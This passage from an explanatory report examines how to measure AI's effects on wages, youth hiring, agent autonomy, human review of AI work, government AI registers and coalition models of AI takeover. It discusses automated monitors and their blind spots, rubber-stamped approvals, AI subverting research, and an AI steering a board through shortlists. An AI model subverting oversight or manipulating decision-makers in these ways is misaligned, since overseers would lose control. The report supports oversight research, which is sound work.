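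| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every scenario, and nearly all the additional income goes to capital. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Workers' share of income starts at 60% in these scenarios, so an employee-pay share of about half does not put the United States close to the extreme scenario.

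The scenarios barely diverge before 2028. Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one, so officials cannot yet use the labour share to tell which is under way. In the modest scenario, the labour share also falls by 0.6 points in total, about as much as it fell because of chip profits in the earlier example.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and government responses. Some economists who reviewed it doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

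### An "AI share of GDP"

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and the 100-task model shows why adding one would be hard. AI receives 1% of the income when it is nearly free and 50% when a single supplier controls it, even though it does 50 tasks in both cases. A share based on payments would therefore mainly measure how much AI's owners can charge.

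Much of AI's effect would also appear elsewhere in the accounts. Suppose a law firm pays $20 for an AI system to review contracts and saves $1,000 of staff time. The $20 is the AI company's revenue. The other $980 goes into the law firm's profits or lower fees for its clients, and no statistic attributes it to AI. If the AI company is abroad, the $20 counts as an import, so a country could delegate a lot of work to AI and still have an AI share near zero. GDP also largely excludes people's free use of AI at home.

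Even AI's own equipment is hard to separate from other capital. A data centre may run a chatbot and an online shop on the same machines, and a warehouse robot combines AI software with motors and steel. Korinek and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all capital, including computing power, as one good. In their substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of the work, raises productivity by about 3% and raises GDP by 8.3%. Any of these figures could be taken as AI's contribution, but none is the share of income that AI's owners receive.

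It would be more practical for statistical offices to publish separate figures, such as what firms spend on AI services, how much they invest in data centres, and how much of each comes from abroad. They already produce supplementary accounts of this kind for tourism. The AI figures would measure spending, but not how much output would be lost if AI became unavailable.

### Young workers

If AI reduces the need for people, the effect may appear first among beginners, because employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff.

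Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. They therefore put young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

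The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not a count of lost jobs. If each group of occupations employed 100 young people and ten moved from the exposed group to the less exposed one, the gap would be 18% with nobody out of work. Moves like this may explain some of the real gap, but probably not all of it, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2% while employment grew in every older group.

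Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, with little sign of extra departures. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, so wage data alone might not have shown the change. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, according to Anthropic's usage index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences predate ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

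The US Census Bureau's working paper *You’re (not) Hired* used government employment records to compare combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. This supports the payroll findings with independent data. However, hiring began to fall immediately, which is surprisingly early if AI was the cause, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

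*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But departures fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

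By contrast, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI. A newer study by the agency also found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

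### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. A firm with 100 employees might once have hired 20 people a year and lost 20, and now hire 15 and lose 15. It has cut hiring by a quarter but still employs 100 people. This is roughly the pattern in France, and it explains how a study that finds less hiring and a study that finds steady total employment can both be right. Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies suggest a similar pattern.

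Asking firms directly has a similar weakness. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. But a firm that would have grown without AI and instead stayed the same size would also report no change.

National economic conditions also affect young people's employment. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. If hiring is weak everywhere, young people will struggle in all jobs, and comparing those more and less exposed to AI will show little difference. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the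 overall drop in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but also reports that young people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers in those fields rises.

The American gap also has rival explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had expanded on cheap borrowing cut back. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes another theory, that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. This effect is hard to distinguish from that of AI because both involve the same jobs. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) notes that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate.

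The gap remained after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each of the two explanations. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI is therefore a plausible part of the cause in the United States, though how large a part is still unclear.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can give misleading results. A firm that adopts AI may already be growing faster than its rivals, which would hide any jobs it cut, and firms that haven't adopted AI may stop hiring because they expect to adopt it. A stronger design would follow similar firms from before they gained access to AI and count their hires, departures and promotions separately. Promotions matter because beginners who are never hired cannot become the experienced staff who might one day have to do the work without AI. That loss would not show up in total employment until the current senior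 staff began to retire.

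## Measuring how far AI agents work alone and whether people still check them

Researchers measure how much AI agents do without anyone intervening, and how closely people check the results. An *agent* is an AI system that can act, for example by running code or sending messages. These measures are needed because payroll records show whether a firm still employs people, but not what those people do once AI carries out part of their work. An engineer who corrects an AI system all day may earn the same salary as one who approves its work unread. Most of the data comes from software development, where people first used agents on a large scale, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

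### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research and development AI does, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to publish these figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

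The research index uses a scale of *automation levels* from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI had found that the tasks in O*NET, the American catalogue of occupations used in Anthropic's usage index, were far too broad to track the automation of AI research.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People without AI | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
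| AL1 and AL2 | People, with AI assisting | |
| AL3 | People and AI in collaboration | Between 64% and 74% |
| AL4 | AI leads and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI with no human involved | 0% |

In February the share at AL4 was still below 1%. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person can do all this without understanding the result.

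*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the figures. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most detailed kinds of task. For instance, a branch for preparing training data might divide into collecting text and removing duplicates. Anthropic used Claude to investigate how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to assign the level.

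The percentage of work that AI leads depends on how much each task counts. If AI leads three of ten kinds of task, and those three take up a tenth of the staff's time, it leads 30% of the work when every kind of task counts equally and 10% when tasks are weighted by time. The percentage also depends on where the line between levels is drawn. If many tasks are just below AL4, a modest improvement in the agents can move most of them up to it within months, which may partly explain why the index rose so fast. The list of tasks dates from July, so applying it to February would leave out anything that staff did in February but had stopped doing by July.

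### Claude's ratings of Claude

The index measures Claude and also uses Claude as the rater. Using a separate model for the final judgement helps with random mistakes by the first model, but not with mistakes that both models tend to make. For example, Claude might give AI too much credit because agents leave a full written record of their work, while a decisive remark that a researcher makes in conversation leaves none.

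The low figure for February provides a weak check on how often the judge wrongly counts tasks as AI-led. Suppose AI led 20 of every 100 tasks in August, and the judge misclassified one in ten of the tasks AI led and one in ten of the rest. It would correctly count 18 of the 20, wrongly add 8 of the other 80, and report 26%. With the same error rates, it would have reported about 10% in February even if AI had led no tasks. It reported less than 1%, so it probably adds tasks wrongly less often than that, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way and from equally good records.

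A stronger check would be to have the people who did a random sample of the tasks rate them without seeing Claude's answer. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed post on a Korean developer forum, Park (2026) says that to verify the index, outsiders would need a method shared by all companies and a test of the judge by a third party or with another company's model. Such a model would at least probably make different mistakes. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, and let them monitor figures like these.

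Staff surveys, the obvious alternative to having Claude rate the work, also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey on model use was weak evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing and detail of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

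METR later spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

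This makes it more credible that Claude does a large part of the work, but it can't confirm the 26% figure. A company could double its pace with AI leading only a tenth of its tasks, if those tasks had been delaying all the others.

### How long agents run and when people step in

The best evidence on agents used outside Anthropic comes from customers' use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks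 better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have learned to trust the agent with bigger jobs.

From mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers can shift the 99.9th percentile of run length, as they can the automation share in chat. If they double the number of runs but start none of the longest ones, the percentile falls, because only one run in two thousand now lasts as long as one in a thousand did before.

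Running time is an awkward measure of autonomy, since a faster model needs less time for the same job and an agent that divides a job among several others finishes sooner. It is also hard to compare with METR's test results, which are given in the hours a person would need for the same task. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a later result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A model might do a five-hour task in twenty minutes, so the gap between five hours and a running time of 45 minutes doesn't measure unused ability. Anthropic acknowledges this but still concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

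The same study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

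That explanation is plausible, but not every interruption is a check. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If these proportions are the same for everyone, experienced users corrected or informed Claude more often than beginners did, but still in only about 3% of runs, compared with under 2% for beginners.

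A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. People might have stepped in less because Claude's work improved or because they paid less attention. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

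Product changes can also make earlier and later data incomparable. When Anthropic collected this data, Claude Code asked for approval at each step unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which lets Claude proceed without those requests, the default on several plans. The rate of automatic approval will therefore have jumped when the default changed, even if users trusted Claude no more than before.

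### Who makes the decisions

The time an agent spends working alone doesn't measure how much its user decided, so Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions instead. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, an AI classifier lists the meaningful decisions, labels each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributes it to the user or to Claude.

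On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

In sessions that the classifier rated as expert, an instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts also succeeded more often. A large amount of unsupervised work is therefore poor evidence that someone has lost control, and may even mean they knew exactly what to ask for.

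Like the Stanford group's finding on who set the direction, the 70% figure measures influence more closely than an automation share does, but it has three weaknesses. It counts all decisions equally, so choosing to release a product counts the same as choosing its colour scheme. It excludes sessions with no user present, which are a substantial part of the activity and presumably involve fewer decisions by people. And when a user accepts a suggestion, it's hard to tell whose decision it was. In the February study, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). A user who always takes the first option has formally made a planning decision, but Claude's ordering has determined the outcome.

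### How much there is to check

People supervise work by checking it as well as by directing it at the start. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines *oversight* of a research process as the extent to which someone understands it and uses that understanding to control it, for instance by looking for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more to review, or by leaving people with less of the hands-on knowledge needed to spot mistakes. It can also narrow the gap, because agents keep detailed logs, can be monitored constantly, and take over routine work, which gives people more time to review.

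At Anthropic, other AI systems do most of the checking. In August 2026, an automated monitor examined every action that agents took on the company's internal systems, more than a billion, and blocked about 20,000 (0.002%). A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so that the system ranks as most urgent, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

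A coverage figure of 100% therefore measures how much the monitor checks, not how many problems it misses. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. Park says it would help to publish how often the monitor detects known malfunctions and to let independent testers try it.

Comparing agents' hours with employees' hours gives a rough sense of how much work people would have to check. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. If that many ran around the clock for a week, they would log about five million hours, the same as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. But an agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a test to finish, so the ratio doesn't measure how much there is to read. A company would also need to know how much its agents write and how fast its staff can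 review it.

Suppose agents work six hours for every hour that employees do, and reading everything the agents write would take each employee half the working week. The table shows what happens when the agents' output doubles, and then doubles again, while the number of employees stays the same.

| Agents' output | Time needed to read it all | Share read if staff spend half their week on it | Share read if staff spend four hours of a 40-hour week on it |
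|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Half a week | 100% | 20% |
| Doubled | A full week | 50% | 10% |
| Doubled twice | Two weeks | 25% | 5% |

After one doubling, reading everything would take all of the staff's working time, and after two they would not have enough time to do it. A survey of the hours employees spend on review would show no change in either of the last two columns.

Nobody needs to read everything. Managers don't read every email their staff send, and programmers almost never inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Chan and colleagues make much the same comparison, noting that higher-level programming languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. Programmers can ignore compiler output because decades of use have shown that compiler bugs are rare. Whether people can safely ignore most of what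 agents produce likewise depends on how often the agents make serious mistakes, which someone has to measure first.

Companies also face commercial pressure to read less of the code AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output. When review is the slowest step, a company can produce more by spending less time on it.

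### Telling a check from a rubber stamp

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes this to suggest that manual review can become a habit, and reports that auto mode did as well or better on every measure it tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for this problem, in which people stop looking closely at what they are approving after approving enough requests.

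An approval rate alone can't show whether people are still checking an AI's requests, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses those 30 and a bored one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the bored one catches, on average, about one dangerous request. The rate at which people overrule an AI is therefore useful mainly alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI was wrong. If the share of refusals drops from 3% to 1% while the AI's error rate stays at 3%, reviewers are missing more errors, but if the error rate drops too, they may be checking as well as ever.

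Short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. A manager who approves forty AI-drafted decisions in ten minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each, which is too little to read a page. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer read the document, because it may have been open on the screen while they did something else. A company can therefore use timing to find reviews that can't have been genuine, but not to confirm that the others were.

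The most direct test of human review is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of harmless bags. For AI-written code, a company could insert faults into a small share of the changes awaiting approval, and remove them before the code goes into use. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 69% and 91%. To be reasonably sure of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, the company would have to plant about 300 errors in each period. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones agents make. If they are easier to spot, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

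Companies can also investigate defects that surface later, which Chan and colleagues call an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*. For each defect, the company establishes how much human and automated review the work had received, how serious the defect was and how long it went unnoticed. A run of serious defects in work that people had formally approved would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But this evidence comes late and covers only the defects that somebody found, so the 19 faults that users reported after the Bun rewrite are a minimum.

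Two independent reviews of the same work can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all defects, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 38 different defects, so about 12 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, which is a particular risk when both are copies of the same AI model.

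Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that they produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Accounts belonging to fleets of automated agents received far fewer comments still. People may be checking less, but the code may also be cleaner, or automated reviewers may be dealing with small problems before a person looks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting errors in the code and measuring how many the human reviewers catch.

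### A set of metrics for AI companies

No single number settles how well people oversee automated research, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to use together. They include the following.

| What the metric is about | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Tests of AI on research tasks; randomised trials that compare people with AI |
| How far people rely on it in practice | Surveys of staff; AI's use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers divide their time |
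| How the organisation is changing | Number of researchers; distribution of computing power; capital's share of research spending; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
| How well oversight works | Reviews of past defects; incidents in which AI subverted the research process |

Some of these measures take little effort to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists, and they expect reviews of past defects to take the most effort. They want governments to collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. They also want outside researchers to estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

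A single metric can mislead, so it helps to combine several. If a research team doubles its review time from five hours a week to ten while its agents produce four times as much, each piece of work gets half the attention it used to. Similarly, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions could be harmless if the AI is good at them, but Chan and colleagues would be much more worried if defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time.

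Permission lists deserve more attention than they usually get, because they show everything an agent is allowed to do, including what it hasn't done yet. A company that lets its agents start expensive training runs has delegated that decision, even if no agent has started one yet. The lists are also easy for an outsider to check.

As Bodkin and colleagues object, the proposal doesn't set a point at which someone has to act. They make the same complaint about the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. OpenAI reports, for example, how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths, but neither company has said at what level of any of these figures it would slow down.

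Setting such a level is difficult. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold. The underlying problem, according to one participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, is that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

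### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose the *comprehension audit*, a test of understanding that leads directly to a decision. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam. No one person has to know everything, but each key aspect needs someone in the room who understands it.

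Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what experts in the field generally know, since nobody could do that.

If they fail the audit, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem, though they can appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to change behaviour, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

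Accounts from staff at AI companies suggest a need for such audits. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they don't know why. A programme of audits could establish how common such experiences are, which these individual accounts don't show.

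To estimate the pass rate for the company as a whole, the auditors would have to choose at least some of the work at random. Under the proposal, they look for important contributions, which is sensible for preventing harm but makes the pass rate a poor estimate for all the company's work. A small number of audits would also leave the estimate uncertain. If 20 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, as many as 14% of all the company's work might still fail, at the 95% confidence level.

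A harder problem is that an audit tests what people know on the day of the meeting, whereas the safety of a change depends on what they knew when they approved it. With a week's notice, an engineer who understood nothing at the time of approval could ask Claude to explain the code and then pass. The company would still gain an engineer who understands the code, but the audit would overstate how carefully its staff check. To avoid this, auditors could give only an hour's notice or, in a random sample of cases, ask engineers for a short unaided explanation when they approve a change.

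Even a perfect score would not show whether reviewers can change anything. An engineer may see what is wrong with an agent's work and approve it anyway, because the release is due on Friday and rejecting the work would hold up thirty colleagues. A company that wants to know whether its people still influence the work should therefore also record how often reviewers object, how often the work changes as a result, and who has the authority to overrule them.

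## Measuring who decides in government

The law usually names the official or body that must make a government decision, so formal authority is easy to look up. AI's influence on the decision is harder to determine. The main public evidence comes from registers in which agencies list the AI systems they use.

### What the registers count

The US federal inventory is the best known. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published the latest edition in April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 uses, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%. The first starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, and the second from about 2,130.

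Neither percentage measures how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, mainly by adding research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the 69% falls to about 51%.

Many of the listed systems are also not in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,040 deployed systems, 440 pilots, 1,479 still in development or purchase, and 314 that agencies have retired. Another 338 entries have no listed stage. Global Government Forum's figure of 1,818 "deployed or piloted" systems equals the sum of the deployed systems, the pilots and those 338 entries. Between 29% and 38% of all entries are therefore in full operation, depending on how many of the 338 are deployed.

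Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies describe what each system is for, what it produces, who built it and whether it involves personal data. They can report twenty common office uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. According to FedScoop, an OMB official said at a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency can report all the drafting those employees do as one entry in the inventory, just as it would a minor system such as one that catalogues a storage room.

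The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. The first three omissions are a serious gap for studying gradual disempowerment, because part of the argument is that governments need soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. The inventory also has no fields for how many people use a system, how many decisions it affects or how often officials follow its advice.

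The inventory comes closest to answering the last question with its "high-impact" label, which brings extra duties such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that control or "significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety, and they flagged 351. The Trump administration narrowed the test to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies then flagged 445, but the share of the inventory that was flagged fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched over 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their label, including tools that the FBI uses to triage threats. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it's much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision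 than whether it is the principal basis.

Even among systems flagged as high-impact, more than 85% of those in operation lack some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact AI uses.

The UK register is much smaller. Central departments and many other public bodies must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals with the public. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register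 of government AI* has since collected 136, from 73 bodies. Much of the rise comes from a backlog, because the government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for tools that departments already had in March 2025. The UK total is more comparable to the 445 American high-impact uses than to the 3,611, though the UK and American criteria differ. Like the American inventory, the UK register counts each tool once, however many decisions the tool affects.

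### Counting coalitions

In a model published at the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory (the mathematics of group decisions) to describe who can settle a matter. A coalition is *decisive* if its members get their way whenever they all prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

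Suppose a five-member planning board decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, and each member belongs to six of them. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the members one by one.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
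| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. With two AI members, every coalition includes a person. With three, the AI systems can decide matters by themselves, and the people can no longer do so without AI.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*. In *human disenfranchisement*, people drop out of the decision. If the board shrinks from five people to three, the minimal coalitions go from ten groups of three to three groups of two. The change shows in the coalitions' number and size, while their members are all still human.

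The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Any group that wants to decide something must then include every member of that coalition, and the coalition needs nobody else. The coalition could be a set of AI systems that runs a ministry, but it could also be a human dictator or all the members of a jury that must be unanimous, so an analyst who finds a single coalition still has to check who is in it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not recover from an end state run by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

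Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, with the minimum depending on the area. Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI members on the planning board, and requiring at least two people would allow only one.

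Such a threshold can be met even when the AI members win most of the votes. Suppose the two AI members are copies of the same model and always vote together, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI members then win seven times out of eight, losing only when all three people oppose them. Coleman (1968) warned more generally, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, that the power members have under the rules does not predict how they will behave. A regulator would need the voting records as well as the rules, to see whether the AI members vote as a block and how often they lose.

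### Who chooses the options

The third route in the model, *agenda control*, needs no AI members. Suppose five people sit on the planning board, and an AI system cuts 100 possible sites for a hospital to a shortlist of three. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all human. But the 100 sites make 4,950 possible pairs, and the board can now choose between the sites in only three of them. The coalition metrics show this loss if they cover all 100 sites, because the people can no longer secure any of the 97 that the AI left out. If the metrics cover only the shortlist, the people appear as decisive as before.

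No board could study 100 sites properly, so the AI's shortlist can save the members months if it ranks the sites as they would. If the AI picked three sites at random, there would be only a 27% chance that the list included any of the board's ten favourites. The AI could also steer the board towards a particular site by listing it with two that nobody would accept.

An agenda setter that can keep making new proposals is even more powerful. Suppose five districts share a budget of 100, and the setter wants the money for its own project. The setter has no vote, and each proposal needs the support of three districts.

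| | A | B | C | D | E | Setter's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| After the second | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 76 |
| After the third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 96 |

Three districts gain at every step, so every proposal passes, and the districts end up with 4 between them. These districts consider each vote in isolation, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that looking ahead does not always protect voters. The agenda setter gets "dictatorial power" if, for every outcome except its favourite, there is another that both it and a majority prefer. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge and that the setter can respond after each vote. An AI system that supplies one shortlist has much less power than this, and members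 who can add their own proposals have an obvious defence.

Asking the voters whether the process was fair would probably not expose the problem. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, ran experiments in which the designer of a committee's procedure could steer its choice by setting up subcommittees and picking voting rules, and the participants thought the procedure was fair.

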